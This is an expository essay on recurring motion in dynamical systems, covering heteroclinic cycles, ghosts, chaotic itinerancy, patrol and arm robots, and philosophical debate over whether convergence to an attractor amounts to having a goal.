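In many models of neural networks, the most strongly driven group of cells silences the others and remains active. In papers of 2001 and 2008, Mikhail Rabinovich and colleagues proposed an alternative, winnerless competition, in which groups of neurons take turns as the three species do. In a simple version, the firing rate rᵢ of group i obeys

drᵢ/dt = rᵢ(Sᵢ − rᵢ − the sum of ρᵢⱼrⱼ over the other groups),

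where Sᵢ is the input to the group and ρᵢⱼ is how strongly group j inhibits it. If each active group strongly inhibits its predecessor but only weakly inhibits its successor, the activity can approach a heteroclinic cycle. A stimulus that changes the inputs or the inhibition can change which groups take part and in what order, so the sequence could represent the stimulus.

Their evidence came from recordings of the locust's antennal lobe, which receives signals from the smell receptors. Different odours set off different sequences of neural activity there. As Barendregt and Thomas describe the proposal, one can represent this activity as movement along a heteroclinic cycle. The recordings fit that idea, but a reproducible sequence could also come from a limit cycle, or from a path that the neurons follow only once for each stimulus.

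Barendregt and Thomas study a model of feeding in the sea slug *Aplysia* in which three groups of motor neurons inhibit one another in a ring. If cells never become active spontaneously, the model has a heteroclinic cycle, and with their coefficients each stay near a saddle lasts 1.4 times as long as the one before. Adding spontaneous activation at a rate of one hundred-thousandth is enough to turn it into a limit cycle that still pauses near each saddle. When the groups are small and activation is weak, random fluctuations make the rhythm quite irregular, with a standard deviation in cycle length of about 58 per cent of the mean.

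*Awakened oscillations in coupled consumer-resource pairs* (2014) concludes that in practice a limit cycle passing close to saddles is indistinguishable from a heteroclinic cycle. A trajectory approaching a heteroclinic cycle would stay longer near the saddles on each pass, but noise in any real brain prevents this lengthening.

Changing the noise could help distinguish a heteroclinic cycle from a limit cycle that passes close to a saddle. On a heteroclinic cycle, making the noise ten times weaker lengthens the stay at a saddle with an expansion rate of 0.2 by about 11.5 time units, however weak the noise already is. On a limit cycle that passes the saddle at a small fixed distance, reducing the noise stops making a difference once the noise is much smaller than that distance. To use this test, however, an experimenter would have to control the noise inside a living brain.

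The distribution of stay lengths is another clue. According to *Quantifying noisy attractors* (2016), stay lengths on a noisy heteroclinic cycle are roughly log-normal. In excitable cycles, where the system rests at each state until noise pushes it over a threshold, the proportion of very long stays falls off exponentially. In *Psychiatric Illnesses as Disorders of Network Dynamics*, Durstewitz, Huys and Koppe (2018) discuss the related possibility that noise makes the brain switch between several true attractors, in which case the switching would stop without noise.

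### Wandering among the remains of attractors

A system can also pause where an attractor used to be. Take the equation

dx/dt = μ + x².

If μ is negative, the system has an attracting fixed point and a repelling one. As μ rises to zero the two merge, and for positive μ both are gone. But if μ is small, x still moves very slowly near zero. Passing through this region, which researchers call a ghost, takes about π/√μ, or 31 time units for μ = 0.01 and 314 for μ = 0.0001.

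Koch and Nandan (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, define ghosts by three conditions: the motion has a slowest point in the region, every trajectory eventually leaves the region, and a small change in the parameters would turn the slow point into a fixed point of the merging type. In their tests, their algorithm for detecting ghosts along a trajectory found ghosts and did not flag saddles, including those of the May–Leonard model. Several ghosts can form a cycle, with the system visiting each in order. Such a cycle resembles a heteroclinic cycle but responds differently to noise.

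In chaotic itinerancy, the system wanders among the remains of former attractors in no fixed order. Kunihiko Kaneko and Ichiro Tsuda developed the idea around 1990. Kaneko's model consists of many copies of a chaotic map, each of which shifts toward the average of them all:

xᵢ(next) = (1 − ε)f(xᵢ) + ε × (the average of f over all copies), with f(x) = 1 − ax².

Copies with equal values stay equal, because they follow the same rule. When copies are nearly equal, the map with a = 2 doubles their small differences at each step on average, while the coupling multiplies them by 1 − ε. Full synchrony therefore attracts nearby states only if ε is larger than ½. At ε = 0.4, small differences grow by about 20 per cent per step on average.

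Kaneko found that for some intermediate values of a and ε, the copies formed a few nearly synchronized groups. These lasted for a while, then broke up into less orderly motion before different groups formed. Tsuda studied similar wandering in models of memory, where a network's activity moves irregularly from one stored pattern to another.

Chaotic itinerancy has no agreed definition. A broad definition covers any irregular wandering with long pauses. Narrower ones require a particular mechanism, such as pauses at attractors that meet only Milnor's weaker definition. An arbitrarily small push may be enough to make the system leave such an attractor. The broad definition is easier to apply to data, but it includes wandering that doesn't involve former attractors, since a network of saddles or random noise can produce similar pauses.

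The same difficulty arises with ghosts. Koch and Nandan object that an earlier definition of ghosts, based on where motion is slow, also covers slow motion with other causes. Their condition about nearby parameter values excludes these cases, but applying it requires a model of the system, so a recording alone may not be enough to identify a ghost.

The remains are poor candidates for targets because the system leaves each of them without being disturbed. If the whole region in which the system wanders is an attractor, that region can be a target, and so can the long-run share of time the system spends near each of the remains, if that share settles. A particular order of visits cannot be a target because the system does not keep to one.

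### A robot that alternates between two places

Engineers have also designed systems for recurring activity. Reverdy and Koditschek (2017), in *A Dynamical System for Prioritizing and Coordinating Motivations*, consider a robot that must keep visiting two places, as a night watchman might. Visiting each place is a task, with an urgency that tracks half the squared distance from the robot to that place. Urgency influences the motivation for each task, and the robot's velocity is a weighted mix of movement toward the two places. The equations for motivation come from a model of how honeybees choose a nest site. They include a stop signal of strength σ, through which commitment to one option weakens commitment to the other.

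Let p be the robot's position on the line between the two places, at 1 and −1, and let d be the difference between its motivations for them. When urgency and motivation adjust very quickly, the model reduces to two equations. With σ = 8, they are approximately, close to the midpoint,

dp/dt = d − p,
dd/dt = −8p + (4/3)d.

The term −8p makes the robot favour whichever place is farther away. Resting at the midpoint with equal motivations is a fixed point, which the researchers call deadlock. Here, small deviations from it spiral outward and grow in proportion to e^(t/6). In general, deadlock is unstable if σ is larger than 6.

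Reverdy and Koditschek proved two results about limiting cases. If urgency adjusts instantly and σ is 8, a stable limit cycle appears through a Hopf bifurcation as the gain on urgency rises past about 10.9. If the gain also becomes infinitely large, the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem guarantees a periodic orbit.

A real robot has finite gains and delays. The proof that a stable cycle survives these conditions when the gains are large enough depends on a conjecture that the multiplier across the orbit is below 1. A numerical calculation gave about 0.48, which supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The evidence for a large basin of attraction comes only from simulations.

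The robot does not necessarily reach either place during the cycle. Integrating the two limiting equations with σ = 8 shows that it turns back only about a third of the way from the midpoint to each place. The equations ensure that the robot approaches the two places in turn, but a patrol that must reach them needs a further condition.

The model is retargetable in Flint's sense. Replacing the coordinates of the two places gives a different patrol, and the same analysis applies if one rescales the gain for the new distance.

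### A simulated arm that follows moving objects

In *When the goal is to generate a series of activities*, Koglin, Sándor and Gros (2019) treat a balanced series of activities as the goal, without prescribing their order. Their simulated two-jointed robot arm moves among three slowly drifting objects. It is meant to follow one object for a while, then leave it and find another.

The arm moves like a mechanical system in a landscape with a low point at each object. While the arm is searching, friction removes energy, so the arm settles near an object. After a while there, the friction changes sign and adds energy until the arm swings away. Friction then returns to normal and the arm settles again. As in the pendulum clock, the state of the system determines when it receives energy.

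The researchers simulated three rules for how the friction changes. The arm spent 44, 69 and 44 per cent of its time following an object, so all three rules produced both following and searching. It switched to a different object between consecutive visits in 17, 7 and 14 per cent of cases, compared with 67 per cent for an arm that chose among the three objects at random. Even under the first rule, where the arm switched most often, it visited the same object about six times in a row on average.

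Koglin and colleagues studied the arm's long-run behaviour in simulations and did not prove any results about it. The arm's motion between visits was chaotic and the order in which it visited the objects varied, but long-run statistics such as the distances between the hand and the objects stayed steady. The behaviour persisted with eight objects and with objects that moved five times as fast. With a single stationary object, the arm settled into a limit cycle.

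The arm's equations treat all the objects alike, regardless of how recently the arm visited them. The researchers suggest giving each object a weight that changes over time, which could make a recently visited object less attractive or impose a definite order, but they left this for later work.

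## When convergence to a pattern of motion counts as having a goal

The patrol robot and the simulated arm have designers who wanted them to keep moving between places. A heated layer of fluid has no designer with such a purpose, but the Lorenz flow that models it still returns to its attractor after almost any disturbance. Philosophers, biologists and cyberneticists disagree about whether such a return counts as having a goal. Some require only that a system stay at its target once it gets there, while others require it to learn.

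### Staying at the target

Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, uses dynamical systems theory to model goals. He imagines individuals that move among states at random. Each has a goal, which may depend on its own history and that of its environment. An individual that enters its goal stays there forever. If the random moves eventually reach every goal, all the individuals end up in their goals. Butterfield sums up the condition as "a goal-state is an attractor".

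This sounds as if a goal must be a state of rest, but his goal is a macro-state, meaning a whole set of detailed states that count as the same for some purpose. "Water between 20 and 21 degrees", for example, covers countless arrangements of molecules. If S is the set of all detailed states, C the goal and T the rule that gives the next state, Butterfield's formula for perfect control is

T(S) ⊂ C.

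Every state must lead to some state inside C, but nothing stops the system from moving around within C afterwards.

His condition therefore covers cycles. For the clock with q = 0.9, the goal could be an energy between 9.9 and 10.1 at the start of each period. A deviation of 0.1 from 10 shrinks to 0.09 one period later, so a clock that enters this band stays in it, even though its pendulum keeps swinging. The band needs some width because the energy approaches 10 but never reaches it.

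Staying in a state or pattern of motion is not enough to count as having a goal. A stopped clock stays stopped, and *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) notes that the only true equilibrium for a living organism is death. A satellite under gravity alone keeps the same energy forever, but it never had to reach that energy from a different one. Butterfield's individuals do reach their goals, but only by chance, and he concedes that his model should not be called control, feedback or learning.

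Requiring a system to stay in a region forever is also too strict, since outside events can push a real system out of any region. The 2014 paper therefore subtracts the probability that the system leaves a region from the probability that it enters. Suppose a system outside its target has a 90 per cent chance of entering it each day, and one inside has a 1 per cent chance of leaving. The difference is 0.89, and in the long run the system spends about 99 per cent of its days in the target.

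### Any attractor, and the charge of triviality

Under the heading "Attractors as boring optimization", Dovetail's wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts that every attractor represents an optimizer. People usually care about optimization that is surprising or impressive, and the page calls the more interesting cases agents. The advantage of this position is that anyone can test it by experiment without first deciding whether a system has a mind or a designer.

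The same page raises an objection to such definitions. Whatever a system does, someone could claim afterwards that it was optimizing for that outcome. Similarly, for any series of choices, one can invent a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) that those choices maximize. *Defining optimization* does not consider the objection serious, but says a good definition should clear it up.

Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021), in *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, adopt the cybernetician Stafford Beer's slogan that a system's purpose is what it does. This may seem to invite the objection, but they also require the system to move in the same direction under a variety of circumstances. A sailing boat can do this by zigzagging against the wind, whereas a leaf goes wherever the wind blows it.

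An observer can answer the charge of triviality by naming the target before the run and showing that many different starting states lead to it and that the system returns to it after a push. If someone records the Lorenz flow for 30 time units and declares that exact path to be its goal, the claim fails, because a second run from almost the same starting state soon takes a quite different path. The attractor as a whole passes all three tests. The pendulum clock's usual swing also passes, but the exact times of its ticks do not, because a bump can make every later tick late. The satellite's orbit fails even if the observer names it in advance, because other starting states lead to other orbits.

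A target that covered all of state space would pass all three tests, so the target must also be small. The observer must also define the system beforehand. *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (2017) argues that whether a physical system shows goal-directed behaviour depends on what one defines as the agent. It also argues that such behaviour requires entropy to fall, because many possible starting states must lead to the goal. A clock's pendulum meets this requirement while the weight sinks, but the clock together with every molecule in a sealed box around it does not.

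### The marble in the bowl

A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl passes all these tests. Its behaviour is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from many starting points, and persistent, because it returns after a push. Yet hardly anyone would say it has a goal. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, the philosopher Mark Bedau calls the task of excluding such cases the equilibrium problem. He quotes the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who admitted that if all such systems counted, the concept would apply to nearly every process and be superfluous.

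Bedau's examples of an equilibrium that consists of motion also include the constant swinging of a frictionless pendulum. This example does not work, because a frictionless pendulum keeps its new swing after a push. A pendulum clock is a better example.

Nagel tried to exclude simple systems by requiring several independent variables. Bedau replies with pendulums that are only slightly more complicated. If the bob hangs from a rubber band, both gravity and the local temperature affect its motion. If the bob is steel and a magnet lies beneath it, two independent forces restore it to rest. Neither change seems to give the pendulum a goal. Nagel also suggested that the balance between disturbance and correction must depend on how the system is put together, as it does in a steam engine with a speed governor. But a marble's return to the bottom of a bowl depends on the bowl in the same way, since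 the marble no longer returns if someone smashes the bowl.

Bedau also objects that defining a system's goal as its attractor leaves no room for malfunction. Thicker oil, for example, makes a pendulum clock settle at a smaller swing. If the clock's goal is its attractor, the smaller swing is now its goal and nothing has gone wrong. Bedau blames such problems with the definition on the attempt to define goals without reference to value. He does not think human interest can supply that value, because undiscovered organisms have goals that nobody cares about, and caring about a marble does not give it a goal.

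One can accept Bedau's point about malfunction and still say that the clock has a target. The oil has changed the motion the clock returns to, and whether this change is a fault depends on a standard that the motion alone does not supply. Having a target in this sense therefore requires less than having a goal as ordinarily understood.

### Attractors that need a supply of energy

*The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness* (Heylighen, 2023) defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor, one that lasts only while energy flows through the system. By this definition, resting at the bottom of a bowl is not a goal for a marble, because the marble needs no energy to stay there.

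Several traditional signs of goal-directedness follow from this definition. The system converges to the same attractor from any starting state in the basin (equifinality), and it can take different paths there (plasticity). If a push leaves it inside the basin, it still converges to the attractor (persistence). These arguments use only the attractor and its basin, so they apply equally to the marble. The energy condition serves only to exclude such cases.

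For Heylighen, a system can have a goal without coming to rest. His *Attractors* (Principia Cybernetica Web, 1998) describes a spring-driven clock pendulum that settles on a limit cycle, and strange attractors on which the motion is chaotic. The 2021 paper he co-wrote allows a goal to be "a stable pattern in time". *Goal-directedness*, by Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn, also on Principia Cybernetica Web, allows a goal to be a range of acceptable states, such as a body temperature between about 35 and 40 degrees, or a distance from a moving target, which can require constant movement to hold steady.

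By the energy condition, the pendulum clock has a goal for as long as its weight sinks, but so does a metal bar kept hot at one end and cold at the other. Heat flows through the bar constantly, its temperature settles into a steady gradient, and any extra warm spot fades. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) object similarly to using the restoration of an attractor as a test of agency. Flames, hurricanes, thermostats and cells can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, but only some of these systems produce the standard that they maintain.

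CLEA's *A Research Story*, from Heylighen's research group in Brussels, also requires a goal-directed system to be a network of processes that reproduces what it consumes, and to recover from a wide range of disturbances. This rules out the metal bar and the pendulum clock, neither of which makes its own parts.

The group also excludes convection cells, the circulating currents in a heated fluid, because a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy them. Lorenz's equations describe such a fluid, and one of their parameters, usually set to 28, is proportional to the temperature difference. If it falls below 24.7, a drop of about 12 per cent, the two steady circulations become attracting. Circulation stops only below 1, a drop of 96 per cent. In this model, a small drop in the temperature difference stops convection only near the threshold where it begins, not at the standard values.

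### Patterns that keep their shape

Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object to the energy condition on different grounds. They studied Lenia, a continuous cellular automaton: a grid of cells whose values change by one fixed rule. At each step, the rule takes a weighted average of the values around each cell, and a growth function converts that average into an increase or decrease in the cell's value, which always stays between 0 and 1. Some starting arrangements develop into compact shapes that glide across the grid.

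The researchers placed blind regions on the grid. Cells in these regions drop out of the averages, and the remaining weights increase to compensate. If a quarter of the weight would have fallen on a blind region, dividing the remaining weights by 0.75 brings their total back to 1. The researchers tested four moving patterns in ten environments, starting each from the centre in 360 different directions. They ran each of the 14,400 simulations for 2,000 steps.

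To recognize a pattern after a disturbance, they sorted its cell values from highest to lowest and compared the list with a typical one. Position and heading do not affect this comparison. They counted a pattern as recovered once the difference, averaged over five steps, fell within the range seen in undisturbed copies. The test can miss some changes in shape, because rearranging the cells does not change the list. But it reliably separated intact patterns from those that had died, grown without limit or turned into something else.

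Three of the four patterns tended to turn away from blind regions, while the fourth usually died when it met one. Lenia's rules include nothing designed for avoidance, so the researchers studied how the patterns recovered to find an explanation. They placed a small blind patch at each active cell in turn. A patch on the right side generally turned a pattern left, and a patch on the left side generally turned it right. Large turns happened only when the pattern became badly distorted and took a long time to recover. The patches that caused these turns were next to places where a patch killed the pattern.

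The surviving patterns regained their shape but not their heading, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. Nothing restores the old heading, just as nothing restores a walker's heading after a push from the side. The patterns can therefore turn, but this does not explain why they turned away from the blind regions instead of toward them. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that the direction depends on the particular pattern and could have been different.

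Lenia's patterns have many of the traditional signs of goal-directedness, but Heylighen's condition excludes them because Lenia has no variable that represents energy. Heylighen excludes a ball in a bowl because its return to the bottom is not "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". Cool and colleagues quote this reason and see no similar one for excluding the Lenia patterns.

The computer that runs Lenia uses energy, but it would also use energy to simulate a marble, so energy use cannot be the relevant difference. Cool and colleagues suggest replacing the energy condition with a scale based on properties such as the number of directions in which an attractor leaves the system free and the shape of the attractor's basin near its edge. They have not constructed such a scale and leave open whether these properties are enough to measure goal-directedness.

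### Learning, anticipation and error

The reviewer who called Flint's condition about disturbances redundant also argued that agency requires learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent must be able to steer many different environments toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. The reviewer was concerned with AI risk, and pointed out that a definition without learning would put pandemics and runaway global warming in the same category as AI.

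A heating system shows the difference. Let x be how far a room is from the desired temperature, and let u be the controller's action. In a normal room,

x(next) = x + u,

but in a room where someone has wired the controls backwards,

x(next) = x − u.

A controller that always chooses u = −x/2 reduces a deviation of 8 degrees to 4, 2 and then 1 in the normal room. In the badly wired room, the deviation grows to 12, 18 and then 27. A second controller starts with the same rule but reverses it whenever the deviation has grown. It does as well as the first in the normal room. In the badly wired room, the deviation grows once, to 12, and then shrinks to 6 and 3.

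The learning controller still fits Flint's definition if the state includes the wiring and the controller's current rule. Its basin then covers both rooms, whereas the simple controller's covers only one. Learning can therefore count as robustness to changes in how the environment responds. The reviewer's criterion requires this robustness over a large class of environments, and handling two kinds of wiring would hardly be enough.

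Other researchers require anticipation. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system goal-directed if it maintains the conditions for its own existence, and an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment based on possible futures. A circadian clock can contribute to anticipation by letting an organism prepare for dawn before any light arrives, but Kai proteins alone in a test tube have no organism to prepare.

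Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* sets the criterion that is hardest for a permanent rhythm to meet. It treats goals as transient attractors that guide behaviour. Goal-directed behaviour must begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances and end in a meaningful way, for example because the organism recognizes success or gives up. It must also be able to go wrong. A pendulum clock's swing cannot meet the requirement about endings because it never finishes anything.

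Barandiaran and Rama also describe goals as nested, with some behaviour serving as a means to others. A person who walks to a door starts walking, corrects any drift and stops on arrival. The steady gait is an attractor that serves the goal of reaching the door. This account fits walking better than treating the gait as the walker's final goal, but it does not help with systems whose rhythm serves no further goal.

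### A profile of several properties

If learning, resilience and basin size all come in degrees, a yes-or-no answer loses information. A single score would not be much better. The measure that subtracts the probability of leaving from the probability of entering gives a marble in a deep bowl the maximum score of 1, higher than any animal that can die. López-Díaz and Gershenson instead propose a profile of several properties, some of which cannot be ranked against one another.

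Flint's robustness and retargetability fit into such a profile. The table shows how five systems rate on these and on the yes-or-no criteria. The walker is a passive machine on a ramp, and the heteroclinic cycle is the three-species model without noise.

| System | What it keeps once reached | Attractor? | Far from equilibrium? | Learns? | Robustness | Retargetable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
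| Pendulum clock | its usual swing | yes | yes, while the weight sinks | no | high above the starting threshold | no |
| Circadian clock | its daily cycle, in step with daylight | yes for the Kai clock, unclear in single animal cells | yes | no | high, but some light pulses nearly stop it | timing only |
| Passive walker | its gait | yes | yes, while the ramp lasts | no | low | no |
| Lorenz flow | the attractor as a whole | yes | yes for a real fluid | no | very high | only with a controller |
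| Heteroclinic cycle | the whole chain of states and paths | yes | yes for living populations | no | high unless a species dies out | no |

None of these columns excludes a system because it keeps moving. Neither Butterfield's condition nor Heylighen's requires a single resting state, a requirement that would exclude all five systems.

One entry in the circadian row is unclear because noise may sustain the rhythm in single animal cells. Without noise, such a cell would settle at steady protein levels. It would still need energy to make and break down the proteins, so those steady levels would be its goal by Heylighen's definition, even though an observer would see a rhythm in the noisy cell. The rhythm could still be a target if it is treated as a distribution over many cells, since its average amplitude recovers after a disturbance.

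For the Lorenz flow and the heteroclinic cycle, the entry about equilibrium depends on what the equations describe. A real fluid needs heating and animals need food, but the equations themselves contain no energy supply, so simulating them raises the same problem as Lenia.

The entry for the heteroclinic cycle lists the whole chain because the system leaves each single-species state even when nothing disturbs it. Someone who watched only part of a long stay near one of these states could easily conclude that the populations had settled for good.

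Robustness does not match ordinary judgements about goals very well. The Lorenz system, a simplified model of a heated fluid, returns to its attractor from almost every state, whereas a passive walking machine falls easily. Yet the walker probably looks more purposeful to most people than the fluid does.

All five have the same entry in the learning column, although the human circadian clock comes closest to an exception. Its period shifts slightly toward the day length it has been following, so it keeps a trace of its past environment. But this small adjustment to one kind of signal falls far short of learning how an unfamiliar environment works and steering it toward a goal.
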